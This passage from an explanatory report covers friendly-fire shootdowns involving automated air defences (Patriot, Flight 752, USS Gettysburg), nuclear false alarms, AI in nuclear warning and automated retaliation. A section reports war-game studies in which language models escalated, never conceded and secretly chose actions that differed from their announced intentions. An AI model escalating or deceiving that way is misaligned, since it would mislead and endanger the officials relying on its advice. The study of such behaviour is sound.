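The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23 when a Patriot battery detected it. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's flight path happened to match them.

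A friendly transponder reply would have prevented the launch. But the Tornado's encrypted transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure, and the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted alternative. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider air picture that battalion headquarters could have provided.

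The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had spent too little time on the particular threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had delayed firing. But waiting was dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading straight for their radar.

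The F/A-18 was shot down on April 2, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). A battery's screen showed an approaching ballistic missile that did not exist. Such false tracks can appear when several radars close together interfere with one another. The launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. An officer at headquarters ordered the battery to make them ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. The interceptors then hit White's jet.

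By this account, nobody specifically decided to fire. The crew relied on the standby setting to keep a human in the loop. The order to get ready removed that safeguard and left the crew on the loop with no time to intervene.

False tracks were common enough that a television reporter travelling with a Patriot battery noticed them. Robert Riggs says in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw "spurious targets" labelled as ballistic missiles. Some did not exist, and others were US aircraft. Patriot showed operators the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so a false missile could look much like a real one.

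The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated both losses. It concluded that Patriot had operated with too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors. The identification problem had shown up in earlier exercises. The board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

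Crews had trained to trust the software because Patriot's designers expected heavy missile attacks, in which operators would have no time to check each target. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The board noted that dozens of batteries watching the same sky could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If software mislabels one observation in a million as a missile, it will make about three of these dangerous errors in three million observations.

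The base rate also explains why Patriot's record looks bad per engagement but good per sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two of 11. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* counts three of 12, or 25%, presumably by including the fighter that bombed the radar. The two losses amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. A commander deciding whether to leave automatic fire switched on needs the per-engagement figure, since it measures how often a decision to fire was wrong.

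John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, was on the team that assessed the human side of these failures for the laboratory. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the Army had in effect handed control to the machine without preparing crews to supervise it. Training consisted largely of drills in which good performance meant processing targets quickly and following the procedure. Crews learned little about when the software was likely to be wrong, although its developers and testers knew that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. Requiring such a crew to approve each shot would change little, because they would have no basis for refusing.

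### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. The government left the country's airspace open. A few hours later, a short-range missile unit near Tehran shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

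Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They found that the unit's crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, which left every bearing wrong by about 105 degrees. An error of that size makes an object 10 km away appear about 16 km from its true position and rotates its apparent heading by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

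About 25 seconds after detecting the aircraft, the operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Some 20 seconds later he fired without permission, and about half a minute after that he fired a second missile. Iran's rules did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said soon after the disaster that the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide, but the investigators' timeline shows about 45 seconds between detection and the first launch.

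Iran both fired the missiles and investigated the crash, which makes independent checks especially important. A Canadian government team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iranian authorities for recklessness and a long series of failures, and criticised Iran for focusing on one operator without explaining the decisions behind his mistake.

The misalignment is a plausible cause of the wrong identification, but it does not explain the launch. The crew could have noticed such a large error by checking where their screen showed any airliner on a known route. Even if the system had tracked an unknown aircraft correctly, that would not have entitled the operator to fire.

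### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US fighters returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier and its escorts against air attack. The Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises it.

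The Truman's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC, the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 interceptors at what its crew took to be more cruise missiles, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The targets were F/A-18 Super Hornets. The two crew members of the first, which was equipped to refuel other aircraft, watched the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone. Then the interceptor turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered them. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another interceptor heading towards them. They accelerated and were about to eject when its rocket motor burned out. The interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship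 had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

#### What failed in the equipment

The ship's IFF equipment, which should have recognised the jets as friendly, had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies or failed to match a reply to the right track, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports.

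The ship also had problems with Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and friendly aircraft report their own positions. The network failed for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shooting. But investigators found that its performance had been noticeably degraded in the preceding hours and weeks, and that the ship had particular trouble with the position reports.

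Other sensors could have filled some of the gap, but the Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. Because several sources of evidence were weak at once, the system labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

An "unknown" label is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the IFF equipment is broken. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 aircraft were hostile, and about a third of those that failed to reply were hostile. If the ship's equipment cannot receive replies, all 1,000 aircraft appear silent, and only 1% of them are hostile. A crew unaware of the fault would overestimate the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile more than thirtyfold.

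#### What failed among the people

The operators on duty aboard the Gettysburg did not know that IFF was not working, according to The War Zone. Crew members who did know had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

They also believed, wrongly, that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Had that been true, an unknown object approaching the carrier during a missile attack would very likely have been a missile. The air defence plan for the night had not received full approval or reached every unit. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against the Houthi response. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to object. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged.

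Crews with more practice together might have caught the error. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea days before the shootdown. One officer in the group told investigators that their joint training had lasted two days and left no time to try again when something did not work.

Investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and went against the "totality of information" available. Investigators found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. They also criticised people throughout the crew for failing to voice concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy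 removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

The Gettysburg's crew showed an unusual kind of automation bias. Patriot crews in 2003 followed a "missile" label, but the Gettysburg's crew relied on the absence of a friendly label, which does not look like a fault. The Navy's public findings do not establish whether software or a person first identified the jets as cruise missiles. The Navy held the captain responsible for the decision to fire.

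#### Nearly five minutes without a cease-fire

The carrier's staff had their first warning that something was wrong at 11:25, when a military lawyer on duty noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

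This delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, because both interceptors were already in the air by 11:26. But it could have led to another shootdown, since the ship had targeted a third friendly aircraft and nobody had formally withdrawn the ship's freedom to shoot.

The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have been difficult, because he would have had about a minute to learn of the first mistake, understand it and override the ship. The investigators' stronger criticism was that, before the first launch, people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to forcefully challenge the captain's understanding of the situation.

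#### How much the equipment explains

Navy officials said that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, but the Gettysburg was the only one reported to have shot down a friendly jet, which suggests that the software fault was not enough to cause the mistake. The mistake also depended on the crew not knowing about the fault, a false belief about which aircraft were still flying, and nobody correcting the captain.

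Better people would probably not have been enough either. Even a crew that knew IFF was broken would have had to tell returning jets from missiles at night, during an attack, using radar, radio and a flight plan that had changed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess the combined effect of the equipment problems and lack of practice.

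### Friendly losses in the 2026 war with Iran

Official statements do not yet explain what caused the friendly-fire losses of 2026. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait early on March 2, local time, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" the jets during an Iranian attack, and that the cause was under investigation.

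Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, although the term "air defences" suggests missiles fired from the ground. If the sources are right, a pilot probably fired the missiles, and the loss has little to do with systems such as Patriot.

On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks, and its pilot ejected safely. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An anonymous official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Neither account mentions a role for automation, and the full investigation continues.

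### Sorting the cases by cause

The older cases have several causes each, but the main one differs.

| Case | Main cause | What else contributed | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | A rule that treated unidentified aircraft as hostile | About 7 minutes from take-off |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software applied the wrong label | No transponder reply, poor links to other units | About 1 minute |
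| F/A-18, 2003 | Software tracked a missile that did not exist | Automatic mode, an order that made the launchers ready | Almost none once the launchers were ready |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned radar gave false data | Broken link, operator fired without permission | About 45 seconds |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and position data were missing, and nobody challenged the captain | Little joint training, false belief that all jets had landed | Enough, according to investigators |

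These causes need different remedies. Better classification software might have saved the Tornado but not Iran Air 655, which Aegis had tracked correctly. A display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing could have helped the crew of the Vincennes, and a clear warning that IFF had failed could have helped the crew of the Gettysburg. Neither would have corrected the radar near Tehran, because nothing in the equipment indicated that its bearings were wrong.

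Shortage of time only partly explains these errors. The Patriot crews had the least time, while the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had more but used it to act on a picture of the situation that was already wrong. Because the defence failed in all of these cases, they cannot show how often crews under the same pressure correctly held fire.

In most of these cases, someone outside the firing crew had better information or could have obtained it. The crew of the Sides had judged the airliner harmless, and the Truman's staff could have checked which jets were still in the air. Patriot's battalion headquarters and Iran's coordination centre had a wider air picture, but the links to them were poor or broken. Asking such a source is more useful than having the same crew recheck the same screen, if the link works and the answer arrives before the last moment to fire.

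## Nuclear attack warning, false alarms and AI

Warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia have reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Each time, people found the mistake before anyone launched a missile. Armed forces are now considering AI for parts of nuclear warning, and researchers disagree about whether it would give leaders more time to decide.

### From the sensors to a leader

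Infrared satellites detect what may be rocket plumes. Software on the ground then filters out other sources of heat and estimates where each missile came from and where it is heading. Several minutes later, once the missiles rise above the horizon, radars detect them directly.

In the United States, officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, compare these reports and state how confident they are that the threat is real. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), software already does much of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the results. If the officers consider the threat credible, the Pentagon's command centre sets up the presidential call described in the earlier timeline. In Russia, the warning goes through the General Staff to the president and defence minister, who have briefcases for communicating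 with the nuclear forces.

Each person in this chain passes on less detail than they received. The president hears a level of confidence, an estimate of the attack's size and a list of options, and has no time to look at the sensor data. If a false track enters the system early, the president cannot tell it from a real one and depends on somebody further down the chain to notice the error.

### The case for and against launching on warning

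Supporters of launch on warning argue that it strengthens deterrence, because an attacker gains little by destroying silos that are already empty. It also lets a government retaliate while its leaders are still alive and able to communicate with their forces.

Opponents reply that most of this benefit is available without the risk. Bläsius and Siekmann note that a country whose forces can survive an attack has enough time and weapons to retaliate after the warheads land. Waiting also removes the main uncertainty, because nuclear explosions confirm that the attack is real, while a warning could be caused by sunlight on a cloud. This matters because missiles launched on a false alarm cannot be recalled.

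The disagreement therefore depends largely on what would survive an attack. The United States keeps several hundred warheads on submarines at sea, so it would lose relatively little by waiting. A country with few submarines, or with a command system that one strike could destroy, has a stronger reason to launch early. Even so, the United States keeps the option of launching early, and Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists reliable data about an incoming missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Each country is therefore at risk from the other's false alarms as well as its own.

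### Four false alarms

| Date and country | Cause | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979, United States | Data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system | About six minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 3, 1980, United States | A faulty computer chip produced false missile counts | A few minutes | The counts kept changing, and the sensors showed no missiles |
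| September 26, 1983, Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes | Petrov decided within minutes and was certain after about 23 | The supposed attack was implausibly small, and radars later showed nothing |
| January 25, 1995, Russia | A Norwegian research rocket resembled a US submarine missile | Several minutes | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

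In 1979, NORAD was testing software on a computer connected to the live system. Screens at several command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. NORAD later built a separate centre for testing.

The 1980 alarm came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to confirm that the communication lines worked. These messages looked like attack warnings, except that the number of missiles was zero. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so screens showed two missiles, then 200 or more. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers then traced it to the chip.

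The Soviet alarm of 1983 was harder to dismiss because the satellite had really detected something. The satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States, and the report passed the prescribed checks. According to bidt, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, should have passed it on as a warning. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and because he distrusted the new satellite system.

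*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggests that Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had passed the warning on. That is possible, especially since US-Soviet relations were very tense, but his superiors could also have waited for data from the ground radars. Petrov's decision removed a serious danger, though it was probably not the last safeguard.

In 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crew. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase while they tracked the rocket. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to treating it as an attack.

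### What an automated system would have needed to know

Simple software checks could have caught the two American false alarms. In 1979, if every track had carried a label showing which sensor produced it, software could have flagged the simulated tracks because they would have had no label. In 1980, software could have compared the missile counts at different command posts with each other and with the original sensor reports. Neither check requires machine learning. But an AI system that received only the finished warning messages would have had the same false information as the people looking at the screens.

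Software could have identified the 1983 satellite alarm as false if engineers had foreseen that sunlight, clouds and the satellite's position could combine to look like a launch, and had programmed this in. Otherwise, the software would have needed to apply Petrov's reasoning that a surprise attack would probably be much larger than the alarm indicated.

A machine could also use that insight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack and a false alarm are equally likely based on the satellite data alone. If one in 100 real attacks would start with only five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look this small, then the size of the attack lowers its probability from 50% to about 2%. But the one-in-100 figure would be a guess, just like the base rate of attacks. An opponent who knew the rule could also start with a small attack so that the software would dismiss it.

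Better detection would not have helped with the Norwegian rocket, because the rocket was real. To identify it as harmless, the software would have needed Norway's launch notice or enough time to establish that the path led away from Russia. Matching rockets to launch notices is a realistic use for automation. A system with access to the notices could have made the match in seconds, provided somebody had entered Norway's.

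### What AI does in nuclear warning in 2026

Public information about AI in nuclear warning is limited, and descriptions of it often mix existing systems with proposals.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Semi-automated software that detects and tracks possible launches | In service |
| Machine learning that removes false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024 |
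| AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into alerts | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in September 2026 |
| Comparing a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detecting faulty sensors | Proposed |
| Deciding whether an attack is real, or recommending a nuclear launch | Speculation, with no public evidence of use |

Agahi describes the middle three. The Northrop Grumman software estimates whether an object is a missile from features such as its speed, shape and altitude. If the software works, operators should have fewer false tracks to examine.

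*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that displays results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear launch decisions. Each alert would include a confidence score. The same alerts could go to a human analyst, a system supervised by a person or a fully automated system, so the request leaves open how much a person would check.

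In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command could make warnings more accurate, but also brought dangers such as system failures and automation bias. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but the department is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. This makes an AI-run launch decision look less imminent, although AI could still influence nuclear decisions through intelligence reports, which affect what leaders expect before an alarm arrives.

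### Whether AI would give leaders more time

The argument for using AI in nuclear attack warning assumes that sensors produce more data than people can analyse in a few minutes, that software can analyse the data faster and more accurately, and that the leader gets the time saved.

The volume of data is the least disputed premise in the case for using AI. Agahi expects that analysts may struggle to process the growing amount of satellite, radar and intelligence data during a crisis. But on Blair's timeline, even instant analysis would save only about three minutes, giving the president ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

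Those extra minutes would also come before radar could detect the missiles. The president would start deliberating at minute 7, but the missiles would not rise above the radars' horizon until minutes 10 to 15, and AI cannot change that. The president would have only satellite data to consider during the added time.

Accuracy is more contested. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons to keep checking an AI system's output, however well it did in tests. People cannot tell from its average accuracy whether a particular alarm is correct. It may make errors that a person would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by fooling neural networks with slightly altered images. Its reasoning is often opaque, so people need extra time to find out why it raised the alarm.

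The software's training data are another problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. In a crisis, governments disperse missile launchers, send submarines to sea and put forces on alert. Software trained mostly on data from quiet years may mistake these precautions for signs of an attack when a false alarm is most dangerous.

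Amoroso and colleagues object mainly to the last premise, because checking the AI's output takes time and may cancel the time saved. If AI saves three minutes, the leader gains one minute when the check takes two, but loses one when it takes four. Skipping the check would keep all three minutes but risk acting on an error. The paper also raises the legal concern that a state that wrongly but sincerely believed it was under attack might claim self-defence.

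This objection makes the gain uncertain but does not rule it out. People already check today's alarms, so only the additional checking that AI requires would reduce the gain. They can do some of that checking while the president's advisers join the call. Some uses of AI could also make checking faster. Software that identified a faulty sensor, or found a launch notice matching a rocket's path, would give people something specific to confirm.

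The balance of risks also depends on whether the AI can confirm an alarm or only cast doubt on it. A system that could only cast doubt would be safer, because its errors would make a mistaken launch less likely. If it wrongly dismissed a real attack, a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate, but the error would be far more serious for a country without survivable forces.

### Whether the data can support a machine's judgment

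Bläsius and Siekmann argue that the data behind an alarm are vague, uncertain and incomplete, so no method of reasoning can draw a certain conclusion from them. This objection would apply even with unlimited time to check.

They illustrate this with the rule that birds can fly, which usually holds but fails for ostriches. Software can apply such a rule until it meets a contradiction and then correct itself, but if nothing contradicts the conclusion, it cannot detect the mistake. A rule that a large rocket rising from the sea near Russia is probably a submarine missile would work the same way. The Norwegian research rocket was an exception, and the only information contradicting the rule's conclusion was in a message the radar crew had not received.

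They also expect the data to become harder to interpret, because growing numbers of drones, satellites and pieces of space debris will produce more signals that resemble threats.

Political context could help software avoid treating a false alarm in peacetime as seriously as one in a crisis, but this evidence is even less certain than the sensor data. The Soviet Union tried using such context in a computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of a US first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Its bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

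A more recent example is Preview, a project the German military started in 2018 to predict crises and wars with AI. Bläsius and Siekmann know of no connection between it and nuclear warning. But they worry that officials assessing an alarm might take it more seriously if they knew such a system had forecast a war, even though the forecast would contain no information about whether missiles were in the air.

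The objection works against anyone who promises certainty, but the cost rule described earlier requires only a probability. People face the same uncertainty. Bläsius and Siekmann accept this and do not claim that humans always judge better. They think a machine might have avoided shooting down Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, because it could have considered the size of the radar echo and the flight plans. They suggest that the crew that fired gave too much weight to the political situation.

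That example is weaker than it looks, because the unit's misaligned radar would have given a machine the same wrong bearings. A machine that compared its radar data with flight plans might have detected that an airliner was missing from one place and an unknown object had appeared in another. Whether it would have identified the object correctly depends on what its designers had prepared it for.

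They use Petrov as the opposite example. They think a machine might have accepted the satellite's report and started a response, whereas Petrov hoped the report was false and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. His reluctance worked like a high threshold for launching. Engineers could program such a threshold, but could not rely on the next duty officer to share Petrov's reluctance.

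### Automated retaliation

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a semi-automated retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once officials switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

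Perimeter waited for explosions instead of launching on warning, and it left the final decision to a person. Explosions are much harder to mistake than a flash on a satellite image. The system may also have reduced the pressure to launch early, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths had less reason to act on an uncertain alarm. But it could still fail, for example if an accidental explosion coincided with a communications breakdown, and the officer in the bunker would have had little independent information. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system still existed, but its current condition is not public.

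The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own automated system to guarantee nuclear retaliation, because new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond. Their argument assumes that an attack could prevent all retaliation, which seems unlikely given the US submarines at sea. An attack could more plausibly cut the link between leaders and submarines, but better communications could address that without letting a machine make the decision.

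Automation could also help an aggressor by making its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader could back down at the last moment. If a machine will launch automatically, the leader has given up that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

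They tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They first saw an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin would order the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public saw one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

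| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defied the threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed defying an automated threat, against 11% for a non-automated one |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
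| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without (no significant difference) | Support for defying the threat about 9 points lower with automation |

The second experiment removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. With that weaker wording, automation no longer had a clear effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, since automation made them more likely to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

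In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the result more simply, saying that automated threats were more credible. The public found them more credible, but the MPs, who are closer to the people who would make such a decision, did not. In all three experiments, explicit nuclear threats worked better than ambiguous ones, whether or not they were automated.

The scenario also favoured automation by telling participants that British and US intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that, because it could demonstrate the system and then secretly disable it. False alarms would also be much more frequent than in ordinary nuclear warning, because the imagined system would launch if it detected NATO strike aircraft, and military aircraft fly near Russia far more often than anyone launches nuclear missiles. In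 the first experiment, the public rated the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher with automation. The MPs saw no significant difference.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave as leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models control eight fictional countries over 14 turns. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

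A more recent exercise, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), attracted wide press coverage. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine were open-ended.

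The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so 7% is a single case. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

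The deadline appears to have made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

Payne also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The chance that a model will choose a nuclear strike in any given situation can be much lower, because each game had about 31 actions on average. If every action had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

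The main criticism is of a rule about accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never a milder one. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation. Payne reports this, but the 14% in the table still includes both cases. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

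Including accidents was reasonable because they happen in real crises, but their results should not be counted as the models' choices. According to the critique, aggression also tended to win these games, which makes the models' aggression less surprising. Still, the accident rule cannot explain why the models never made a concession.

Such games can reveal tendencies that matter if officials ask a language model for advice, such as a reluctance to concede or a change in behaviour near a deadline. They can also show that a model that seems restrained in one scenario may escalate in another. But the models in Payne's games were told what their opponent had done, apart from whether it was an accident. They did not have to decide whether a satellite had detected a missile or a reflection, so the games cannot show how often a model would mistake a false alarm for an attack.

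A better test would give a model incomplete sensor reports from both real and false alarms, and measure how its estimate changed as new data arrived. Researchers would have to invent new cases, because models have probably read about Petrov and could recognise the answer. Human experts would also need to assess the same cases, to provide a comparison for the model's error rate. The test would still cover only advice from a language model, and not the software that detects missiles, which works very differently.

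### Too much information for one person

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers. One of these is AI's effect on the people who decide whether to launch. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Reports and images could arrive faster than anyone could absorb them, and some would be false or misleading. A president who had seven minutes to decide and received a new report every ten seconds would have 42 to consider.

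AI can contribute to the danger even when it works correctly. In one hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The movement is ambiguous, but the detection brings it to the attention of a worried official in the middle of a crisis, and the official takes it as a sign of hostile intent.

False information can have a similar effect. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning a response to an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Lillis and Cohen's sources said that the report was false and that AI had been involved in producing it. There was more time to find the error than there would be with a missile warning, but a report like this could make leaders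 more willing to believe an alarm that came soon afterwards.

Slovic and Lin also draw on *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and without further US deaths. Among participants told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war. Support was only slightly lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

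Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike, which would kill 2 million, fell to 5.1%, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40%. Most of them chose the smaller one, which seemed more acceptable next to the larger.

The participants were ordinary citizens facing no deadline or real attack, so the results cannot predict what a president would do after a warning. The experiments also did not involve AI. But participants' choices changed with the list of options, even though everyone received clear casualty figures. Whoever prepares a president's list, with or without AI, can therefore influence the decision even if all the facts in it are correct.

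## What a human can check in the time left

A person supervising a machine has to notice a problem, understand it, decide whether to intervene and then act. How far they get depends on the time left and on whether they were already paying attention.

| Time left | What a supervisor can usually do | Case described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Nothing | The child in Santa Monica |
| 1 to 5 seconds | Brake, steer or press a stop button, if already watching | The Uber car in Tempe |
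| 10 to 20 seconds | Run a short, rehearsed check | The crew of the USS Carney |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Compare two sources or ask another unit | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado |
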